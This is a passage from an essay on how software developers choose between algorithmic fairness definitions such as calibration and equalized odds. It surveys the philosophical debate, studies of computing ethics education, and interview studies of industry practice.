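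In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher answers by changing the example. Suppose the coins are made in factory runs, and every coin in a run has the same bias. Each coin's label is based on how other coins from its run have landed. A society uses the predictions to hand out something scarce that it has decided to distribute by lottery. The predictions now depend on other people's coins and the stakes are high, but the algorithm still seems fair.

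This answers the objection as stated. However, unlike the coins in a run, people with the same credit record aren't identical. Nothing in the factory corresponds to a bank refusing a reliable applicant because unreliable people have similar records.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related problem that the philosopher David Gray Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness." It occurs because disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. For example, living in a poor neighborhood predicts default, so a poor person who would repay a loan has trouble proving it.

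Grant defends a revised version of equalized odds as a requirement of fair procedure. The revised version sorts people by whether they qualify at the time of the decision, not by what happens later. Under the standard definition, someone in room A whose coin has a 0.75 chance of heads but lands tails is a false positive. If qualifying means having a coin that favors heads, both rooms have error rates of zero and Hedden's counterexample no longer works. But a bank can observe only who repaid, not who qualified, so it can't compute the revised metric directly from its records. The revised definition still conflicts with calibration when base rates differ.

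Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, gives error rates a more modest role. Any cutoff reflects a judgment about how bad one kind of error is compared with the other, such as jailing a harmless person compared with releasing a dangerous one. Fairness requires giving these errors the same weights for black and white defendants. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, but treats a difference only as a sign of possible unfairness, because the ratio also depends on base rates.

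The loan example illustrates her caution. The bank has the same true and false positive rates for both groups, but it makes 8 false positives and 12 false negatives in group A, compared with 14 and 6 in group B. The ratio of false positives to false negatives can mislead even when base rates are equal. In Hedden's example, it is 3 to 1 in room A and 4 to 4 in room B, although the algorithm uses the same cutoff for everyone.

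The encyclopedia also describes a proposal by Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, who consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for advantaged groups. The coin algorithm passes this test because nobody could predict room B's coins any better. A bank's model might fail it if the bank had never tried to collect useful data on poorer applicants.

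### What calibration guarantees

Hedden argues for calibration on the grounds that without it, the same score would mean different things in different groups. If a risk score of 0.7 meant a higher risk for men than for women, a judge would have a reason to treat men and women with that score differently. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration can't guarantee that scores mean the same thing, because every person belongs to many groups.

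Hu's example concerns people who all have a risk score of 8, which is supposed to indicate an 80% chance of some outcome. The table shows how often the outcome occurs in eight groups of equal size.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, age 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, age 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, age 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, age 20 | 90% | 70% |

The average is 80% for black people, for white people and for each age, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. It isn't calibrated by sex, since the averages are 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. For Emily, a white woman of 20, a score of 8 means a chance of 80% if we class her by race or age, 67.5% if we class her by sex, and 70% if we use all three.

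Philosophers call this the reference class problem and have no agreed solution. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every possible group. The problem doesn't arise in Hedden's rooms because the people in them have no race, sex or age. Hu adds that if developers knew the right group for each person, they could look up that person's probability directly and wouldn't need calibration to protect anyone from a misread score.

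Hu leaves open whether some other argument could support calibration. One could reply that a score needs to be calibrated only for groups that have suffered serious discrimination. This would keep calibration useful as a check, but choosing the groups requires another moral judgment. If the developers chose race and left out sex, Emily's score would still be misleading.

Fleisher argues that calibration isn't necessary for fairness. In his counterexample, a city must decide which houses need their lead paint removed. Missing a house could poison a child, and the work is cheap by comparison, so the city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so a 10 indicates a higher risk for them than for white homeowners. The scores aren't calibrated, but nobody has a reasonable complaint. Hedden could answer that his argument is about predictions,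 and that a 10 here is an instruction. This answer seems right, though it means that calibration applies only to scores meant as estimates of risk.

Loi and Heitz took a position between these in 2022. They argued that a lack of calibration is unfair in some cases but not in others, so an example that supports either calibration or equal error rates doesn't generalize.

### How stable philosophers' judgments are

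Philosophers sometimes disagree about a case even when they all accept its numbers. Benjamin Eva, another critic of calibration, imagines a system that scores drivers by their credit record alone. It assigns a risk of 5% to drivers with good credit and 10% to those with bad credit. Among old drivers, the actual rates are 2.5% and 5%. Among young drivers, the rate is 3.75% regardless of credit. The score isn't calibrated by age, but Eva considers it fair to both age groups because old drivers lose out at one score and gain at the other. Hu thinks it is unfair to young drivers because it divides them by credit, which has no bearing on their risk.

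More calculation wouldn't settle the choice of a fairness definition, partly because philosophers mean different things by fairness. Hu points out that Eva is concerned with fairness to groups, Hedden with fairness to individuals in virtue of their group membership, and Loi and Heitz with non-discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the literature has "a hole at its very center" because scholars haven't clarified what they think fairness requires.

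Testing definitions on invented cases also assumes that a trained person's reactions are fairly reliable. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this assumption in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave hypothetical moral dilemmas to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside academia, and varied the order of the dilemmas. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterward. In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers were no less susceptible than other academics to the order and wording of cases. Neither time for reflection nor self-reported expertise on the issues reduced the effects.

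These experiments used dilemmas such as whether to kill one person to save several, not fairness metrics, and a quick survey answer isn't the same as a position that has survived years of criticism. They also didn't test whether philosophers are better at finding flaws in arguments. But they give a reason to distrust any definition whose main support is that an example seems fair to an expert.

### Fairness without the institution

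The philosophers might also be asking about the wrong thing. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025), who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, argues that fairness belongs to a whole decision-making system, including the institution and the people it affects. He now thinks much of the debate rests on a category error, because calling an algorithm alone fair gives it a kind of property it can't have.

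In one of his examples, the introduction of risk scores for bail decisions in Kentucky benefited white defendants more than black defendants. Megan Stevenson found that the difference came from the judges. Those in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than those in racially mixed urban areas. Within the same county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. A developer could not have seen this from the scores alone.

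Narayanan also discusses software that screens job applicants. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists who tested one video-interview tool found that the same video got a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Such a tool could satisfy statistical parity and still demean everyone who has to perform for it. Employers mostly use these tools for low-paid work such as retail and call centers, so the harm falls mainly on people with lower incomes. Fairness metrics don't measure this because they usually compare groups within a single system.

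Hedden's distinction between predictions and decisions suggests a reply. He agrees that people can use a fair prediction unfairly, and he thinks this is why we should assess the prediction and the decision separately. He compares the problem to a congestion charge, which takes a larger share of poor drivers' incomes. A city would do better to keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners than to abandon the charge or add complicated exemptions. Similarly, if a bank's scores are sound and its cutoff causes the harm, the bank should change the cutoff. The Kentucky case, which supports Narayanan's argument, also supports this reply, because we have to separate the scores from the judges' behavior to know what needs fixing.

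Fleisher's account narrows the disagreement further. He treats a fairness metric as evidence about the algorithm or the larger system around it, much like fingerprints in a murder case. Fingerprints on the weapon don't prove guilt, and someone can be guilty without leaving any, but a detective would be foolish to ignore them. Narayanan and his textbook co-authors similarly call fairness metrics diagnostics at best and say that developers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy.

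The metrics can still be useful if the category-error argument is right, but a developer who has chosen the right metric may have settled very little. Hedden acknowledges that the people who design an algorithm often have no power over how others use it.

### Who has the right to choose

Even a developer who knew which fairness definition was morally correct might not be entitled to impose it. In 2016, Amazon was using a data-driven system to select neighborhoods for free same-day delivery, on grounds of cost and efficiency. A news investigation found that black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in a qualifying neighborhood. The case raises the questions of how large a disparity is acceptable and how much of the country's past injustice Amazon is responsible for correcting. Narayanan says that scholars can produce a fairness definition to support almost any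 answer. He thinks these questions should be settled through democratic politics, including public debate as well as elections, and that scholars should try to change public opinion rather than steer decisions directly.

He adds that the technologists who build a system for a public service lack the authority to set the system's goals. His example is organ transplants, where the people in charge must weigh the number of lives saved against other considerations, such as whether some patients are more deserving. The move to algorithms has given priority to total benefit, apparently without much public awareness or debate.

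In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) gives another reason not to leave the matter to experts. He argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness favor the interests of the decision-maker, such as a bank, because they define bias as a departure from profit maximization. If he is right, even a developer who compares the standard definitions carefully is choosing from a list that already favors the decision-maker.

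The best reply is that having the authority to make a choice doesn't make the choice right. Majorities can be unfair to minorities. Narayanan himself reports that redistribution is unpopular with the American public, so a democratic answer to the Amazon question might well leave the disparity in place. Voters and officials also need reasons for preferring one definition to another, and moral philosophy is one source of them. On this view, philosophers can advise, but neither a philosophy degree nor a computer science degree still entitles anyone to decide for everyone else.

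A public body would still need expert help to choose a fairness definition. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials discover what they value by comparing specific policies, and can't rank their values in the abstract first. If this is true of fairness, a city council can't just tell developers how much equality it wants. Someone who understands the definitions has to show the council what each would do to the people affected.

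### What training could still provide

Training might give developers the right answer, give them better reasons for their answer, or just make them aware that they are making a choice. It does not yet seem able to give them the right answer, because experts such as Hedden, Grant, Hu and Fleisher disagree about whether calibration or equalized odds is necessary for fairness. A course that taught one definition as correct would be teaching its instructor's side of an open dispute.

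Developers can more realistically expect moral philosophy to give them better reasons for their choice than to settle it. Fleisher proposes that they ask which moral principles matter in a given setting and what they know about the social facts, and then work out what a fair system's results would look like. Suppose a credit score is meant to help consumers judge whether they can afford a loan. A fair score should be equally informative for black and white users, so a failure of calibration would be a warning sign. If base rates differ, unequal false positive rates are expected and don't count as evidence of unfairness.

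Fleisher reaches a different verdict on the COMPAS risk score. In court, a false positive can mean needless imprisonment, and he thinks the gap in false positive rates is much stronger evidence than the scores' calibration. Hedden could accept the facts and still blame the way courts use the scores, or the society that produced the different base rates. Training wouldn't remove this disagreement, but it would help developers see that it is about where the unfairness lies, not about the numbers. It would also help them spot bad arguments, such as the defense of statistical parity that Hertweck and her colleagues showed to be faulty.

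The easiest thing for a course to teach is awareness that a technical decision can involve a moral choice. A developer doesn't need a theory of justice to understand that past hiring data can't show whom a company ought to hire, or that a software default may carry a moral assumption. Narayanan says the worst case is when technologists set a system's goals according to what is technically convenient. Developers need more than awareness to decide what to choose instead, but without it they can't consult anyone about the choice or hand it over to the people with the authority to make it.

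## Reviews of curricula and evaluations of ethics courses

Ethics training might at least make developers aware that they are making a moral choice, but many computer science students graduate without any. *Do I Have to Take This Class?* (Weichert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the degree requirements of 250 bachelor's programs in 33 countries. Only 33% required a course on the ethics of computing, and 46% didn't offer one. Evaluations of ethics courses mostly find that students become more confident and more alert to ethical problems, but they don't test whether students can choose and defend a fairness definition.

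### How many programs require ethics

Weichert and colleagues included 148 universities from the top 200 of the QS ranking for computer science, plus 102 other American universities in the top research category. They had to leave out universities that publish no course information in English, so Asia, Africa and South America are underrepresented. They counted only standalone courses that deal mainly with the ethical, legal, policy or social side of computing. This included "Legal Aspects of Computing" but not a machine learning course with a week on fairness. They also excluded general courses in moral philosophy, although such courses are close to the training Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito want developers to have.

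| | US public | US private | Outside the US | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs reviewed | 106 | 39 | 105 | 250 |
| Ethics course required | 45% | 26% | 24% | 33% |
| Ethics course is one way to meet a specific requirement | 6% | 15% | 2% | 6% |
| Ethics course is an elective | 14% | 23% | 12% | 15% |
| No ethics course offered | 35% | 36% | 62% | 46% |

Many degrees outside the United States take three years and leave little room for electives, which probably explains part of the gap. Weichert and colleagues reply that when students can't choose their courses, the department has more responsibility to include ethics. They also found that higher-ranked American universities were less likely to teach ethics. Of the 26 in the top 100, 14 offered no ethics course, compared with 5 of the 17 ranked between 100 and 200. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance.

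The review misses ethics teaching inside technical courses. In *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science*, Barkhuff and Zegura (2026) counted both this embedded teaching and standalone courses in a random sample of 100 American programs, including some at small colleges, and found that 55% required ethics in some form. The gap between the two results narrows when only American programs are compared, because 58 of the 145 in the larger review, or 40%, required a standalone course. The remaining gap may come from the embedded teaching, the different mix of colleges, or both.

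Students are most likely to encounter fairness metrics in a machine learning course. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026) cites a 2019 finding by Jeffrey Saltz and colleagues that only 12% of technical machine learning courses had any ethics content. The share has probably risen since then.

Accreditation puts some pressure on departments to teach ethics. ABET, which accredits computing degrees, expects graduates to be able to make informed judgments that take ethical principles into account, but it doesn't require a course on the subject. Barkhuff and Zegura found that accredited programs were more likely to require ethics. In a survey of nearly 140 instructors, summarized by Weichert and colleagues, most supported teaching ethics, but 40% agreed that it takes students' attention away from core computing. In a European survey, 73% of the universities that taught no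 ethics cited a lack of time, and half said their staff lacked the expertise.

Even a required course may teach little about fairness definitions. Casey Fiesler and colleagues analyzed 115 syllabi that instructors had submitted and found that most covered law and policy, privacy, philosophy, and inequality and justice. About a third of the courses had an instructor with a philosophy degree. A student could learn a lot from such a course about why biased software is wrong without seeing an example of two fairness metrics that conflict.

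### Short modules in technical courses

Some universities instead embed ethics in technical courses, usually by having a philosopher teach one or two sessions. Kopec, Magnani and colleagues evaluated one such program at Northeastern University in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*. They ran modules in seven sections of five courses in fall 2021, with a total starting enrollment of 462, and registered their study plan in advance.

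One module in a course on data mining and machine learning dealt directly with fairness definitions. Students first worked out what makes treatment fair and what makes an outcome fair. They then played an online game in which they tried to design a fair hiring procedure, and discussed whether any group's procedure had met both standards. The module also covered how philosophical accounts of fairness compare with the formal criteria used in computer science, and whether there could be ethical grounds for rejecting a model that predicts perfectly. This last question is a good one for future developers because a perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, so students who object to it need a moral reason from outside that metric.

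The Northeastern team wanted to change four beliefs they often met in class: that technology is a neutral tool, that ethics is a job for the compliance department, that the law settles what is right, and that every moral problem has a technical solution. They report that modules of at most two class periods improved these attitudes. Students also felt more motivated and better prepared to deal with ethical problems. But feeling prepared is a weak sign of skill. A student could feel ready to choose between predictive parity and equalized odds without knowing that it is usually impossible to satisfy both.

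Researchers at the University of Toronto have studied how long such gains last. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two of their earlier studies, which used a questionnaire on students' interest in ethics and their confidence in handling ethical issues. A first module raised the scores, but further modules in the same semester didn't increase students' confidence. Scores fell between semesters, and a new module returned them to the earlier level. This looks more like the effect of a reminder than the gradual growth of a skill, though the questionnaire might not detect such growth.

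A follow-up study, *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?* (Horton, Liu and colleagues, 2024), examined whether the modules led students to learn more about ethics on their own, and whether students on work placements were better at recognizing ethical issues and found the modules helpful. The results suggest a positive effect, but the paper says the question needs further study. Part of the evidence is students' own opinion of how much the modules helped, which students may not judge well.

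### Longer courses

Full courses give students more time, but their effects are harder to isolate because students often choose to take them. In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) developed a questionnaire that measures how far people recognize the social effects of computing and feel able to act on them. They tested it on two samples of American computing students and professionals, with 474 and 464 usable responses. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a six-point scale, and those in the second sample also said whether they had completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism.

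People who had taken an ethics course scored higher on some of the scales, after adjustment for age, gender, ethnicity and student status. This correlation may exist partly because people who already care about ethics sign up for such courses. The yes-or-no question also did not distinguish a semester of moral philosophy from a class on professional codes.

However, people who had taken a course also believed more strongly in "techno-solutionism", the idea that technology alone can solve social problems. When fairness definitions conflict, a developer who believes this might look for an algorithm that satisfies them all, though the impossibility theorems rule one out in most real cases. The Northeastern modules were meant to correct this belief, so the effect may depend on what a course teaches.

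In *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework*, Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues (2025) tested whether students notice ethical problems without being told to look for them. They compared 67 students from a technology ethics course with 315 students with similar majors at the same university. The course covered the main ethical theories, cases of harm from technology, and role-plays of software development. Participants first read about products whose ethical problems nobody had pointed out, a sensible precaution because asking about ethics can itself make people think of it.

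The students from the ethics course were more aware of possible harms and more inclined to consult people with different perspectives. Foster-Hanson and colleagues don't claim that the course caused this, since its students had chosen to take it. But people have to notice a problem before they can decide what to do about it, and many standard tests of moral reasoning skip that step by telling them what the problem is.

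The University of Colorado Boulder taught ethics throughout a graduate machine learning course in spring 2024. Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari (2025), in *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula*, describe lectures on explainability and fairness, homework on topics such as predicting who is hireable, and a team project in which students tried methods for reducing bias. The course also introduced "equality of opportunity" as an alternative evaluation metric. Students rated 28 statements about ethical AI before and after the course, and answered three essay questions in which they had to identify concerns about particular uses of AI.

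The questionnaire scores didn't change significantly. The average depth of the essays, which the researchers rated from 0 to 3, rose from 1.4 to 1.6, a small but statistically significant increase. Only 33 of the 86 students invited answered both surveys. There was no comparison group and the essay questions were the same both times, so some of the improvement could come from practice.

The essays were still probably the better measure. One of the 28 statements was that an AI technology can be ethical if it benefits some groups but not everyone. Jayapal and colleagues put agreement with this statement in the same group as unquestioning trust in technology. But a prioritarian could agree with it after careful thought. Prioritarians give extra weight to gains for the worst-off, but they still count a gain for any group as an improvement if it leaves nobody else worse off. A rating can't distinguish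 a prioritarian from someone who hasn't thought about the matter, while an essay at least gives the prioritarian room to explain.

### The skill these evaluations don't measure

Choosing a fairness definition takes more than awareness. A developer at the bank would have to judge what a loan does for applicants and who has a claim to one, work out which metric follows from those judgments, and test it on cases where it might give the wrong answer. None of these evaluations measures that ability or compares it between trained and untrained developers. Even the Northeastern study, whose fairness module came closest to teaching it, measured only students' attitudes and how prepared they felt.

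*Teaching Ethics in Computing*, by Brown, Xie and colleagues, reviews papers on ethics teaching published in the main computing education venues through 2022. Abdalla and colleagues cite it to support the claim that only a few studies have observed students using what they learned in realistic situations. *Exploring How AI Engineers Perceive and Develop Translational Ethical Competency*, by Ali, Zhu and colleagues (2026), defines a skill similar to this use of ethics training, the ability to turn abstract ethical principles into concrete engineering decisions. The researchers interviewed 12 engineers to find out what the skill involves but had not yet built a test for it.

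A test is harder to design because philosophers disagree about which definitions fairness requires, so examiners couldn't simply mark a choice as right or wrong. They could still mark the reasoning, for instance by checking whether a developer who picks equal opportunity realizes that it ignores people who would default, or whether one who picks statistical parity can describe a case where equal approval rates would hurt the group they are meant to help. If a university assigned students to training at random and gave everyone this test, it would learn much more than it does by asking them how confident they feel.

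Dougherty proposes an exercise that would give students practice in part of the skill. In courses on the theory of computation, students learn to "reduce" one problem to another. A company that uses a classifier to hire people is in effect reducing hiring to classification. Dougherty wants students to write a short commentary on such a reduction and name something important that it leaves out. The exercise would take little effort to add and seems promising, but it is only a proposal so far.

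Students may not use moral theory even when they know it. In a study by Hedayati-Mehdiabadi that Abdalla and colleagues describe, students in a computing ethics course decided what to do in invented cases, such as whether to deliver possibly buggy software to meet a deadline. Few mentioned the ethical theories they had encountered. They may have used the theories without naming them, but a developer who has to defend a metric needs to be able to state the reasons for it.

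Abdalla and colleagues also surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, all from schools that taught AI ethics in some form, about their job searches. Most ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical issues, and many applied to companies whose activities they objected to. One wrote that they would take an internship "from Satan" to avoid homelessness. The survey had no comparison group without ethics teaching, and looking for a job under financial pressure is very different from choosing a metric. Still, the results suggest that not knowing what is right may not be the main obstacle to acting ethically. Alessia Vlasceanu of the University of Manchester, who led a study of AI engineers, similarly argues that more intensive training for individuals won't help unless their working conditions change.

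Ethics courses may also make developers too sure of themselves. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and two co-authors argued in 2021 that hurried courses encourage engineers to see themselves as lone saviors with social expertise they don't have. Several evaluations count increased confidence as success. If this argument is right, that increase could be partly a bad sign, because a developer who feels well prepared has less reason to consult the people a system affects. Raji and her co-authors want courses to include more law and policy, and to teach students to seek advice from people outside computing.

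### Training for design decisions

Some newer training aims more directly at design work. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by Evans and Maris in which participants' confidence varied by task. They had particular difficulty translating ethics requirements into design measures, and they wanted practice-based training with realistic cases and concrete tools.

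Prégent and Grinbaum developed a training framework in response. It teaches four competencies:

1. Identifying the features of a system that raise ethical concerns.
2. Matching each concern to one of seven standard requirements from a European Commission expert group, such as privacy or fairness.
3. Choosing technical or organizational measures and deciding which matter most.
4. Recognizing when requirements conflict, and justifying any trade-off.

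A session lasts three hours. After a half-hour introduction, groups of up to seven people work on a case for 90 minutes and then compare their answers with other groups. The groups have a checklist of questions and a portfolio of 119 possible measures, from which they can typically choose only eight, so they have to set priorities.

In one case, a company uses software to score how easily its employees might fall for email scams. The software flags an assistant with twenty years of service as too quick to follow leaders' instructions, so a manager drops her from a committee. Nobody had told her the scores could affect her position, and she cannot appeal. Participants must identify the most serious problems and propose ways to address them.

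Prégent and Grinbaum ran eleven pilots with 432 people. More than half were engineering students at a single event in France, and only one session, with 15 people, was specifically for AI researchers and engineers. The pilots were informal, and nobody measured what participants learned, but trainers noticed several recurring difficulties.

Participants raised ethical questions easily but struggled to turn them into measures. The training therefore now includes a separate step for matching concerns to requirements. Participants also found it hard to spot conflicts until they had considered specific measures, so looking for conflicts comes last. This fits Lindblom's view that people discover what they value by comparing concrete options. Beginners tended to jump to extreme conclusions, such as that nobody should use a system that might be biased.

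Technical experts sometimes spent most of their time on one technical issue. A team building a lending model could likewise focus on a gap in error rates and never ask whether the loans help the people who get them. Lawyers tended to begin with privacy and discrimination, and many engineers with robustness and safety. Some groups reached agreement after discussion and others didn't. Prégent and Grinbaum advise trainers to accept both outcomes and to help participants trace their arguments back to the moral theories behind them.

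The framework gives practice in justifying a trade-off, which an attitude questionnaire doesn't, but it offers little help with choosing a fairness definition. Thirteen of the 119 measures concern diversity and fairness. They include checking decisions against "context-appropriate fairness criteria", but the portfolio has no method for deciding which criteria are appropriate. A group could rank that measure first, give good reasons, and still not have chosen between statistical parity and equal opportunity.

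## Interviews, surveys and workplace observation

When researchers ask practitioners how their teams choose a fairness definition, most describe projects in which nobody chose one. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 people about machine learning projects in 23 countries. Only three said their teams used explicit fairness metrics. Eleven used ordinary performance metrics such as accuracy as a stand-in, and 12 did little or no evaluation of fairness. (A second count in the same paper gives 2, 16 and 8, so the exact split is uncertain, but both counts put explicit metrics last.)

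### Teams that never pick a definition

Some participants thought that an accurate model was a fair one. Discussing a COVID-19 data set, one said a model is fair if its accuracy is above 80%. Accuracy alone is not enough, because the bank's classifier in the loan example fails both statistical parity and predictive parity even though it is right about exactly 80% of the applicants in each group.

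Twelve participants defined fairness mainly in terms of data, which they wanted to be balanced, accurate and representative. Better data solves some problems. An engineer in Ecuador described a system that kept making mistakes about black people because its American training data didn't match the local population. But even with balanced data, developers still have to choose a definition. The bank has exactly 100 applicants from each group, and the definitions still conflict because the groups' base rates differ.

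Boufaied and colleagues also asked who interprets fairness requirements. Nine participants mentioned technical staff and subject experts, seven mentioned mixed teams that included testers or clients, and four mentioned managers. One participant got the requirements from supervisors at weekly meetings, another got them from clients, and a third met with the finance department, which led the team to leave people's "special abilities" out of the model. Ten participants said their organizations didn't formally document fairness requirements. Anyone who takes over such a project will have trouble finding out whether the team had a reason for its choice.

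The most thorough of the three who used explicit metrics was a data science manager in North America, whose team computed statistical parity, equalized odds, calibration and individual fairness, and used the toolkit Fairlearn to chart the trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. The manager also complained that fairness had no clear definition, a problem that computing several metrics doesn't remove. Another of the three, who worked on smart-city applications, gave a very different example of a fairness requirement: the model should predict traffic with equal consistency on all types of road.

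A team that measures fairness may still ignore the result. When asked how they balanced fairness against performance, usability and deadlines, 16 participants said in effect that fairness played no part in the decision. One of them, the data science manager with the long list of metrics, said that fairness would lose priority unless someone made it an explicit product requirement. Six participants treated fairness as negotiable, and one of them would deliver on time and tell the customer that some fairness issues remained. Only four treated fairness as a core value, and two of them said they would extend a deadline for it.

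People tend to exaggerate how much they care about fairness, so the true share who measure it may be even lower than reported. The interviewers explained the concept to participants who didn't know it, one of whom said he was hearing about fairness for the first time. Some of the later, better answers may reflect what people had just learned. On the other hand, the sample included people who worked on wireless communication and remote sensing, where there may be no groups of people to compare, so a missing fairness metric matters less there than it would at a bank. Most participants worked in teams of 4 to 12, so the results may not apply to companies with ethics boards or dedicated fairness staff.

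Other interviews suggest that the lack of a common approach is widespread. Balayn and Gadiraju (2025), in *Harmful Impacts of ML*, interviewed 30 developers with varied education and experience, and found no standard in their concerns or practices. They recruited whoever was available, so their results can't show how common any one practice is. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021), based on 17 interviews, found that practitioners tended to leave responsibility to subject experts and the people who would use the system. This can be sensible, since a loan officer may know things about borrowers that a developer doesn't. But the developer has usually already decided what the model predicts and which errors to avoid, and the loan officer may not realize that these were choices.

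### Engineers at large technology companies

Large companies have more staff to help choose a fairness definition, but their engineers still decide much of this themselves. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 practitioners at seven companies that each serve more than a billion customers a year. All 11 built recommender systems, which choose the products, videos or posts to show people. The interviews took place in 2022, so some of what the practitioners described may have changed.

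At the start of a project, these engineers guessed where the training data might be unfair and wrote metrics to test their guesses. They relied on experience and on metrics from earlier projects, and generally didn't cite academic research. One described the first metrics as "intuition-based." By the end of a typical project, they had written more than five new metrics. About half had difficulty reusing colleagues' metrics, often because nobody had written down what the metrics were for.

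From the beginning, the legal team told the engineers which features, such as sensitive personal attributes, they could not use. The fairness team usually joined only once the system was running with real users, and most engineers could decide whether to follow its advice. One engineer said their team would normally remove a single feature on request, but anything requiring a lot of work needed a broader discussion. This arrangement favors easy changes over important ones. Removing a feature doesn't settle whether to use statistical parity or equal opportunity, and a model can still produce unequal rates from the features that remain.

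The standard definitions of fairness are also hard to apply to recommendations. A shopping site could try to make its recommendations equally accurate for every group of buyers, or to show every group of sellers equally often, but improving one can make the other worse. The participants found such trade-offs hard to resolve, and one said there was no convincing standard procedure for them. Two mentioned having thousands of groups to compare.

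Sometimes engineers couldn't pursue all their goals even when the goals didn't conflict. One participant had to consider statistical parity for job seekers in one region and also check that advertisers complied with different rules in several regions. Doing both is mathematically possible, but the engineers lacked time. Every participant spent 10% or less of their working time on fairness, and most were neutral about whether they should have more. They treated outages, but not fairness problems, as emergencies.

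Yan and colleagues interviewed only technical staff, whom they recruited partly through their own contacts and referrals from participants. The fairness teams might describe the same projects differently, saying, for instance, that the engineers called them in too late for their advice to be useful. Some engineers also wished the fairness team had joined earlier.

### Experts without the authority to choose

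*Pragmatic Fairness* (Smith, Madaio and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 21 experts on fairness or recommender systems, 11 from industry and 10 from universities. If the main problem were that engineers don't know enough about fairness, these experts should have much less trouble. *Measuring the Immeasurable* (Smith, 2025), the dissertation that includes this research, reports the experts' answers in detail.

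Many of these experts understood the moral choice well. One contrasted a political tradition in which fairness means giving everyone the same with another in which it means giving people what they need. The same expert said developers tend to build their own values into a system. Another doubted that the mathematical definitions match what ordinary people mean by fairness.

The people who evaluate a system often can't choose the definition. One expert said it may come from higher up, partly because countries have different laws about what counts as harm or as an underrepresented group. Another said a project or product manager usually decides what counts as success. Evaluators also need the cooperation of the team that owns the model, which may be too busy to help for months.

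Several of the experts chose metrics because they were easy to explain. One preferred comparisons between groups because company leaders understood them, though the expert also thought they captured many of the differences in users' experience. The expert's team had a list of 12 to 15 identity characteristics, which might include gender or ethnicity, but had the resources to test only some of them.

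Others chose metrics because of the data they had. Two experts lacked the demographic data they needed to compare groups, so they turned to measures that cover the whole system. One of these is the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally something is shared, from 0 for perfect equality to nearly 1 when one person has everything. It can be calculated without information about groups, but for the same reason it can miss differences between them.

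Suppose two groups have two sellers each. On one platform, each group has a seller with 90 views and a seller with 10. On another, both sellers in the first group have 60 views and both in the second have 40. The Gini coefficient is 0.4 on the first platform and 0.1 on the second. By this measure, the second platform looks fairer, even though it gives the first group more views than the second.

Business goals limit most of this work. Three of the experts described improving fairness only as far as a performance target allowed. One gave the example of a rule that user engagement could fall by no more than a fraction of a percent. Such a rule limits how much engagement the company will give up to improve fairness, however much inequality remains, and doesn't define a fair result.

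Smith calls this approach "pragmatic fairness" and argues that imperfect evaluation is better than none. It is an example of what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, or settling for a result that is good enough. Smith also acknowledges the drawbacks. Some teams, for example, look for problems by reading complaints on social media, so they investigate only after people have been harmed.

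Smith found the experts through contacts and referrals, so their accounts can't show how often companies overrule fairness staff. But they do show that a person can know the definitions and have thought hard about them, and still not be the one who decides.

### Lenders that rely on accuracy and good intentions

The people who run a company can choose its fairness definition, but they may see no need for one. Some companies in low- and middle-income countries use data from people's phones to decide who gets a loan. In 2023 and 2024, 25 people connected with such companies, mostly managers but also data scientists and investors, gave interviews about fairness. All but one of the lenders said their lending was fair. Most either hadn't considered fairness when designing their models or thought a model was fair to women if it didn't use gender. Others said their lending was fair because anyone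 with a smartphone could apply, or because it reached people banks had ignored.

None of them defined fairness as equal approval rates for women and men, and those who discussed the idea mostly rejected it. One chief executive, who had studied philosophy in graduate school, argued that women in his markets had less money on average, so a lower credit score for them could be accurate and therefore fair. He also thought that lending was a bad way to correct social inequality, because a loan that someone can't repay may harm them. That last point is a good one, and statistical parity can hurt the group it is meant to help for the same reason. But he found the subject of fairness irritating and had begun to avoid it. One person's experience can't show what philosophical training usually does, but it suggests that training may give people better arguments for what they already do.

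Only one person described using a specific fairness metric. Her company, the only one with an ethics committee, compared loss ratios, which are loan losses as a share of revenue. She thought it was unfair for a lender to earn more from one group than that group's risk justified. She had read industry reports before choosing this approach.

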